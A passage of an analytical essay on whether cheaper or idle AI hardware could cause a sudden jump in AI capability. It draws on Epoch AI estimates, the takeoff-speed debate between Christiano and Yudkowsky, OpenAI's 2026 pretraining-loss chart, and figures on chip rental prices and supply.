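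The shortage might be brief. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the tenfold premium would disappear in about 11 months, possibly sooner if the AI researchers made their own software more efficient. By the time expert-level work was cheap, the same budget could also buy a small amount of work well beyond the human level.

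Cheaper hardware can enlarge this workforce even though the model's weights stay the same. If the cost of running the model fell tenfold overnight, the same budget would run 200,000 AI researchers instead of 20,000. If the cost falls gradually, the workforce grows over months instead of all at once. The risk of a sudden jump is greatest when the first expert-level model is already cheap to run.

### Who would notice a speed-up

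Faster hardware changes how quickly a copy works relative to everything around it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world whose computers become faster. If the minds and their world speed up together, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the real world, which seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can follow it only by playing back recordings in slow motion.

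If the minds speed up but their environment does not, they can think for longer about each thing they observe. Their decisions should improve, although Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. If the extra computing power instead runs more minds at the old speed, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society may produce more inventions each year, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

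A faster chip speeds up an AI agent's thinking but not the world around it. The extra thinking time may be nearly all the agent needs for a mathematical proof, but negotiating a contract also involves waiting for other people to respond.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a "speed explosion" could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion, or the other way round. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985. In it, human-level AIs design computer chips and need two years of thinking to double the speed of the chips they run on. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics would limit the speed, but thinks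 the limit could be far above human speed. In a footnote, he also mentions Solomonoff's idea of a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, which is closer to the argument about copies.

The sum comes to four years only if thinking is all it takes to make a faster chip. Suppose instead that manufacturing takes six months of the first two-year cycle, and that the designers can't shorten it. The cycles then last 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, but never less than six. Speed would eventually double about twice a year, but it would not become infinite after four years.

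### The steps that stay slow

The same arithmetic applies to any job that hardware speeds up only in part. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

With 80% of the work running 50 times faster, the whole runs about 4.6 times faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole job if that share runs 50 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time at all |
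|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times faster | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times faster | 5 times |
| 95% | 14.5 times faster | 20 times |
| 99% | 33.6 times faster | 100 times |

A research project might need 40 weeks of thinking and programming and 10 weeks of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 50 times faster would finish the thinking and programming in under six days, but it would still wait 10 weeks for the experiments. Any further increase in its speed would save less than a week.

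*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* suggests that people who doubt the value of speed imagine too limited a version of it. The title refers to a room in an animated series where two people can live through a year, cut off from the outside world, while one day passes outside. An AI running at high speed could still look things up and start experiments in the outside world. Speed would therefore be more useful to it than to people in the room, though the experiments themselves would not run any faster.

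The figure of 4.6 assumes that the AI does the same project in the same way. Researchers with 50 times as long to think would probably plan differently. They could choose experiments more carefully, learn more from each result, or run several experiments side by side. This would shorten the waiting too, though nobody knows by how much.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. Its very rough guess is that they use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Running copies of an AI researcher would take chips from one of these uses, and a cluster running millions of copies can't train their successor at the same time. The article concludes that it makes sense to run no copies if their ideas are no better than those of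 the best human researchers.

That conclusion is too strong. Researchers also write code, find mistakes and interpret results, and a small share of a company's chips could run many copies to do this work. Dean's forecast already allows for most of the objection, since it gives 6% of compute to the copies and 35% to experiments. Companies can also rent chips beyond their own clusters, but extra chips also bring diminishing returns. A researcher on Google's Gemini models, quoted in Inference Magazine, guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster.

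Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. A shortage of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but there is too little data to tell whether they do. Training runs can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of them by repeatedly improving an existing model, but it is unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

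Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the feedback number *r* in three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds one. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data and describe how much progress research effort has produced in the past. They can't show whether millions of copies would have enough chips to test their ideas.

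A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that progress may also depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can split up a problem, coordinate and combine their results. If they do this badly, fewer, faster copies would be more useful. Dean similarly expects companies to shift somewhat towards speed in 2028, because each extra copy adds less than the last.

An experiment in AI research is usually a computation, so a faster general-purpose chip speeds up both an AI researcher model and its experiments. A chip built only to run trained models quickly would speed up the researcher model, but a three-month training run would still take three months.

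## The view that surprise comes from models too large to run today

Cheaper hardware can run more copies of a trained model or run it faster, but it doesn't give the model new abilities. Some researchers expect larger surprises from models that are too big for today's hardware. Engineers could design some of these models now, but no company can afford to train them, so nobody can test them. Others are affordable to train but cost too much to serve to the public. Once such a model is trained, its developer can test it, even if it runs slowly.

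### Models nobody can afford to train

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, the researcher Andy Jones wrote a LessWrong post called *Are we in an AI overhang?* GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending roughly $20 billion a year on research and about the same on equipment. Jones reasoned that any of them could put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger, and a 1,000-fold increase also looked affordable to him. He thought they had held back only because their executives saw language models as blue-sky research. He expected GPT-3 to change their minds and prompt such projects within months.

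Jones was right about the scale but expected it too soon. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an analysis of training trends, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 65 times as much, and dates its training to 2022. By Nesov's estimate, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 may have reached 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2024, 1,000 times as much as GPT-3. The machines for a run of that size cost $4–5 billion, but the run uses them for only about three and a half months. If the machines work for four years, the run's share of their cost is roughly $330 million, well under Jones's $1 billion. The overhang he described was real, but developers took four years and several generations of models to use it up.

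In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave a reason to expect larger models to differ in kind from smaller ones. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they need only train bigger networks on more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps the network predict the data. The main evidence was GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, yet could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that.

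In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagined that researchers in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times more computing power, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He described five projects they could start with ideas they already had, including training a vastly larger GPT and breeding AI systems by simulated evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one would produce AI able to transform the world. If a trillionfold increase is almost certainly enough, the amount needed lies somewhere below that, and developers will cover part of the range within years.

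The thought experiment is about what would suffice, and no one expects the jump to happen. Nesov calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years. Most of the growth came from bigger budgets, since computing per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the same increase takes 82 years. Nesov expects budget growth to slow around 2028 or 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Cheaper hardware alone would then make a tenfold larger training run affordable about every seven years, so a sudden surprise would be unlikely.

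Training text may also run short. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Nesov estimates that a model using one weight in 32 for each token learns most efficiently from about 240 tokens of text per weight in use. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about what a 2026 system can perform, would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but a 2028 run might need 1,400 trillion tokens, which would require enough repetition to do some harm.

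### Predictable error, unpredictable abilities

A model too expensive to run today could have surprising abilities, because abilities don't always improve smoothly with size. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a model's average error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and weights, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Developers can therefore forecast the average error before paying for a large run, but may not foresee those abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

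The usual measure of average error is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better prediction.

An average over so many tokens can barely change when a model learns a new skill. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability the model gives those tokens from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. A developer could forecast the loss to three decimal places and still not know whether the model would learn the skill.

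Forecasts of average loss have worked well in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, from runs that used at most a thousandth, so some abilities can be forecast too. However, *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff as saying that test loss is predictable but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "mysterious ways".

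### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of loss, which raised doubts about the part of the claim that concerns what can be forecast. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a shared measure of progress that developers could use to set safety limits. The numbers come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and OpenAI measured them on code kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values. The middle column below converts each one into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

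| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a factor between four and ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). On the steeper line, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. On AI Impacts' measure, that is a discontinuity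 of about 4.6 years.

Ganguli and colleagues described how loss depends on scale, while OpenAI's chart shows how it depends on the date, so the chart does not refute them. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. If OpenAI abruptly began training much larger models, its engineers could have predicted the loss at every point. If computation had grown steadily, however, the yearly falls in loss should have become smaller, because under a standard scaling law each tenfold increase in computation removes the same percentage of the loss that training can still remove. Either the growth in computation or the improvement in how well OpenAI used it therefore sped up.

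The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, it then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and exploited a "compute overhang" with a few larger runs in quick succession. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to know that it is true. The figures fit it fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, an average of about 0.04 a year. Much of the factor of seven therefore reflects how little loss fell in the earlier period. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems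 to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before then.

If gw is right, this is a case of a scale-up overhang producing an abrupt change, but fixes to the training process triggered the change. Nobody has attributed it to cheaper chips for running models.

AI may have helped too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, writing code faster and running more experiments, but does not connect the agents to the loss figures. Better data may also have contributed. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public training text and each year's public methods, from 2019 to 2025. The newer text cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and the newer methods cut it 3.7-fold. Their runs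 used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and they warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to also learn from poor text.

Part of the bend might come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can shift the score. Mowshowitz doubts that a measurement artefact explains the bend.

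A sudden fall in loss does not always bring a jump in ability either, and ability can jump without one. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching break in 2026. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but stresses that it leaves out this later stage.

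### How large a model fits in one machine

Whether existing hardware can run a given model usually depends on memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, one terabyte holds 2 trillion weights. The standard H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's usual server links eight of them, for a total of 640 gigabytes. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports how much memory these racks have.

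| Machine | Chips | Memory | Most weights it can hold at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 640 GB | 1.28 trillion |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB | about 27 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | about 41 trillion |

These are upper limits, because they leave no room for the KV cache. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model in May 2026, which has a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 on an H100 server. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 4.2 gigabytes, so the server has room for 33 agents. A GB200 rack has room for about 3,000. That is ten times as many agents per chip, although each chip has only 2.3 times as much memory. The rest of the gain comes from storing the weights once for all 72 chips in the rack, whereas nine H100 servers with the same number of chips would need nine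 copies.

In a series of LessWrong comments in 2025, Nesov argued that the size of a group of closely linked chips determines which model sizes make economic sense. Chips in the same server or rack exchange data over much faster links than those between groups. A model that fits comfortably inside one group can serve many users at a reasonable speed. The operator has to split a larger model across groups, and each token then has to wait for data to cross the slower links. Nesov therefore expected much larger models to become practical once companies had installed enough of the new racks, which had larger linked groups. Google's limit was different because its own chips already came in larger groups.

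Training budgets are now so large that the most efficient model to train would not fit in one server rack. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that for a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the most efficient mixture-of-experts model would use about 1.7 trillion weights for each token. If that is one weight in 32, the whole model has 53 trillion weights, which alone would fill two GB200 racks. Developers avoid this by training a smaller model on more text, which wastes some computation but makes the model cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that leading models are now up to 100 times "overtrained" in this way. Training computation is proportional to weights multiplied by tokens, so if that figure refers to text per weight, a model overtrained 100 times is a tenth of the most efficient size and was trained on ten times as much text. Better hardware for running models would let developers move back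 towards the larger size without spending more on training. That would improve the next model but not models already trained.

### GPT-4.5 and the largest models of 2026

GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of a model that its developer could train but not serve cheaply. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, it charged other companies $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. In April it announced that it would stop selling them the model in July and pointed them to GPT-4.1, which it described as similar or better on many tasks at a much lower price. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's size. Nesov's argument implies a high price like this for a model too big for eight-chip servers, but the price could also reflect a shortage of chips or a high profit margin.

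Later events give less support to the idea that cheaper hardware will bring such models into general use. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks by the end of 2025. By the time those racks could have run GPT-4.5 economically, OpenAI had replaced it. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, has a similar pretraining loss, according to Mowshowitz, and benefited from another year of progress in reinforcement learning. Companies used the new hardware for newer models, so the public never saw GPT-4.5 suddenly become cheap.

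In 2026 it became harder to tell why companies limited access to their models. Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at about five times its previous best model, which suggests a larger model, but gave only selected organisations access because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. If cost is the obstacle, a new generation of racks could open the model to millions of people within months, but cheaper memory would not widen access if the developer is waiting for better safeguards.

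### What an early look costs

Examining a model can be cheap even if the model is too expensive to sell. For example, a model might have 20 trillion weights, which fill 10 terabytes, and running it might require reading all of them for every token. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second in theory, and Epoch AI finds that real systems achieve about 30% of that. At that rate, the rack can write about 17 tokens a second for a single user. At Nesov's figure of $4 million per rack, spread over four years, the rack costs about $114 an hour before electricity. An answer of 2,000 tokens therefore takes about two minutes and costs just under $4.

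Even a model with 100 trillion weights would need only four racks. If each rack reads its share of the weights in turn, the same answer would take about ten minutes and cost about $73. That price is too high for a chatbot business, but trivial for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Developers can therefore test a very large model long before most people can afford to use it, so cheaper hardware should later reveal few abilities that developers couldn't already have found.

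Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model must generate enormous amounts of text during training. A developer can easily spend $4 on one answer, but a billion practice answers at that price would cost $4 billion. Batching requests would lower the price considerably, within the limits of memory. A developer might therefore pretrain a huge model, find it only somewhat better than its predecessor, and have to wait for better hardware before training it to reason. OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its last model without built-in reasoning. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much a model can gain without any improvement in pretraining loss, so cheaper inference could reveal abilities that early tests had missed.

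The developer would still see those abilities develop, because this training takes weeks or months and its staff can test the model along the way. They can also try the same methods on smaller models first. People outside the company have much less warning. OpenAI's loss had been falling at the faster rate since about February 2026, but the public could not see this until Pachocki published the chart in November.

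## The view that hardware is used as soon as it pays

OpenAI never offered customers a cheap GPT-4.5, because by the time suitable racks existed, it was using them for newer models. Some researchers expect most advances to follow this pattern. They think companies put each chip to the most profitable use they know of, and that a weak version of any important AI system becomes profitable before a strong one exists. Companies would therefore start investing money and chips in the system while it is still mediocre, leaving no large reserve of unused hardware by the time it could transform the economy.

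### A slightly worse system comes first

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown that fast for four years. A slow takeoff implies that AI has large effects sooner, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones arrive.

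Christiano argues that a company that waits for a better AI system leaves profits to its competitors. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could have raised half that sum six months earlier to train a less capable AI that transformed the economy, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He expects the same pattern in running costs. AI can do almost any task first with a lot of computing and later with less, so the first version is expensive and people use it sparingly.

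He applies the idea to AI research too. Suppose human researchers produce 1 unit of progress a year and AI systems add 0.1, with the AI contribution doubling each year. Total annual progress rises from 1.1 units to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2.6. Its growth rate rises from 9% to 44% over those four years, so people see the acceleration before AI does most of the research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, replied in 2021 that a small improvement in a technology can greatly change its effects. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. He also doubted that investors would spot the weaker system in time, since its results might not persuade a board to spend. His favourite counterexample is the human brain, which resembles a chimpanzee's but has had vastly greater effects. Christiano answers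 that developers try to make every AI system useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness.

Recent history gives some support to Yudkowsky's point about investors. Andy Jones noticed in 2020 that large companies could easily have afforded much bigger models than GPT-3 but had not built them. After ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and then grew about 70% a year. At that later rate, a fourfold rise takes 2.6 years, so this one demonstration brought spending forward by more than a year and a half.

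That reserve of money is now much smaller. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output, and finds that this spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. No company can now raise its spending a thousandfold, as Jones thought possible in 2020.

### The bill for running it

*Takeoff speeds* is mainly about what people will pay to build. *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 forum post, adds an argument about what they will pay to run. It disputes the common assumption that a developer could cheaply deploy almost unlimited copies of the first human-level model. At the time, GPT-3 cost 6 cents per 750 words. A model with 1,000 times as many weights might cost $60 for the same text, about as much as a good human writer. The author guessed that transforming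 the world would take more copies than there are people, so companies would first have to make the model more efficient and build many new supercomputers.

Some commenters pointed out that OpenAI's price was a poor guide to the cost of running the model. One used Amazon's rate for a machine with eight A100 chips, which was $11.57 an hour on a three-year contract. At 250 words a minute, a person's reading speed, GPT-3 cost $1.20 an hour at OpenAI's price but only about half a cent in rented hardware, if the chips ran at full capacity. For a model 1,000 times larger, those costs would be $1,200 and about $5. Chips never run at full capacity, but even at a third of capacity the larger model would cost about $15 an hour, less than most skilled workers.

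In another reply, a commenter described distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. In one experiment, researchers discarded 99% of a model's weights and kept about a third of its advantage over a small model. The commenter also recalled that the best Go programs cost more to run than human masters for only a few months in 2016.

Prices since then favour the replies. Kimi K2.6, the open model that Epoch AI uses as its standard case, costs $4 per million output tokens, or 0.4 cents for 750 words. That is a fifteenth of GPT-3's price, and Kimi K2.6 is far more capable. It has nearly six times as many weights as GPT-3 but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, while GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its weights.

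Spending per worker has nonetheless risen, because agents read and write so much. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains why the newest abilities at any time tend to be expensive. Harder tasks usually take more steps, and the developer pays for those steps with every use, whereas it pays for training once. But the cost of any given ability falls fast.

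Together these trends suggest that employers would adopt AI gradually. Suppose an AI can do many kinds of work, for which employers would pay between $1 and $1,000 an hour. If it costs $1,000 an hour at first, they use it only for the most valuable work. At the 13-fold yearly fall in price that Epoch AI has measured, it becomes worth using for the $1 work after about two years and eight months. With chip improvements of 30% a year alone, this would take 26 years. If new hardware instead cut the initial cost tenfold overnight, all the work worth between $100 and $1,000 an hour would become profitable at once. There would not be enough existing chips to do it all, so the price of renting them would rise and cancel part of the saving.

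In the example, the work is spread evenly across the range. If much of it is instead worth about $40 an hour, use could surge when the cost falls below that, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Supply and demand in 2026

If companies use hardware as soon as it pays, the rapid growth in capacity since ChatGPT should have produced shortages rather than idle machines. Epoch AI tested this in May 2026 by estimating how much text the world's chips could generate. It calculated the output if Kimi K2.6 ran on all 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, at a minimum speed of 35 tokens a second for each user. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of requests, because longer requests take more memory and computation.

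Epoch AI's rough estimate of possible demand is 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, starts using it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year. The tokens that Google processes, and those of all providers together, have grown about tenfold a year. If capacity starts at *S* and demand at *D*, demand catches up after

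*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(10/3.4) years.

| Text read per request | Capacity (tokens written per second) | High estimate of demand catches up | Low estimate catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 18 months | after 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens, typical of coding agents | 6 billion | after about 5 months | after 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | already 8 times capacity | after about 10 months |

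With the end of 2025 as the starting point, the high estimate implies a shortage of computing power for ordinary coding agents in mid-2026. Including the other 60% of the world's computing power would multiply capacity by 2.5 if those chips were equally efficient, which would delay each projected shortage by about ten months.

The demand figures are much less reliable than the supply figures. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are, and a tenfold increase in text from small models needs far fewer chips than the same increase from large ones. Falling prices may have caused some of the growth. More efficient models reduce the hardware needed for each task but make more tasks worth doing, so they can lower or raise demand. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so chips running the best commercial models would produce fewer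 tokens than the table suggests.

Steve Newman reached a similar conclusion from the companies' behaviour. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, he estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022 and still doubles every seven months. Even so, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic and other providers were tightening usage limits or replacing flat subscriptions with usage-based charges. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling, as expected for ageing machines, but then began to rise sharply.

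Memory is also in short supply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The shortage was already making laptops and phones more expensive when he wrote. Newman thinks chip factories are running out of other products they can cut back on to make more AI hardware.

### Rents in the autumn of 2026

The shortage deepened in September. The rent of an H100 rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, because companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones, according to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The cloud company Nebius announced that it would raise its prices for four Nvidia models by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

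Rents then fell, according to a client note from the research firm SemiAnalysis, relayed in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and now rents out data centres, had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The cut removed most of the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply".

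Unsold servers are plainly overhang, but the fall in rental prices looks small beside the earlier rise. On the price index of Ornn, a computing marketplace, the H200 fell 16% from its November high to $6.53 an hour, compared with $4.56 in early September. The B200, a Blackwell chip, fell 8.8% to $9.07, still a third more than its September price of $6.75. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200 was back up to $9.52 by 28 November, while the newer B300 was still getting cheaper.

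EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's explanation that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper to rent, while some large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has chips to rent out, so he has reason to say this, but it fits the largest models' need for closely linked chips. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) adds that new US curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may have freed some capacity for others.

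A few weeks of rents are weak evidence either way, and even the going price is uncertain. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour, well above the $2.74 at which H100s were actually renting. On balance, the autumn's prices fit a market in which new chips arrive in large batches and owners cut prices until somebody rents them, and do not suggest a large stock of machines that nobody has a use for.

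### How many chips could still change hands

Chips already in use can still change owners or be switched to other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five developers in H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation.

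| Developer | Estimate, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world's working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

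Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller companies' models, or serve customers of Google's cloud business. About 4 million more had left the factory but were probably not yet running.

This reserve is real but limited. If OpenAI took over every working AI chip in the world, it would have about nine times as much computing power. Its capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, so that would be equivalent to 1.6 years of growth. In practice, the leaders gain share more slowly. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

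Single deals can move faster than that. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, equal to a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips while trying to link the site to its other data centres. The case shows that a developer can waste a lot of hardware even during a shortage, and that a rival will pay heavily to put it to better use.

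A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research without asking anyone. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could at most double its research computing, which equals about six months of its usual growth. Computing for experiments could grow more, in principle tenfold if experiments get only 10% of a company's chips, as Inference Magazine guessed. That guess may be too low for OpenAI, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that did this would also lose the income that pays for the chips, so it would need to expect a great deal from the research.

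### When a busy chip is still a reserve

High rents show that the present uses of chips are valuable, but not how much more the same chips could earn with software that nobody has written yet. Suppose an H100 earns its renter slightly more than $3 an hour by recommending videos, and a new AI system could earn $30 an hour on the same chip. The new system's owner can outbid almost everyone, and companies that own chips, such as Meta, can switch them to the new system without bidding. Every chip doing $3 work is therefore available to the new system, even if none has been idle. Steven Byrnes's scenario of a far more efficient kind of AI works this way.

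Christiano replies that a system worth $30 an hour will have predecessors worth $4 and then $10 an hour, and that buyers will already have bid for chips to run those. Showing that all the chips are in use therefore cannot settle the dispute, which depends on whether the predecessors exist and whether people can profit from them. Both seem likely for the AI of 2026, since developers release improved models every few months and customers quickly pay for them. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year, and its spending on computing roughly doubled in the second quarter. Christiano's argument is weaker for an unfamiliar method that earns nothing until it works.

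This view also fails if weaker systems go unused for reasons other than their ability. Christiano himself thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to let AI speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds.

### What each side should expect next

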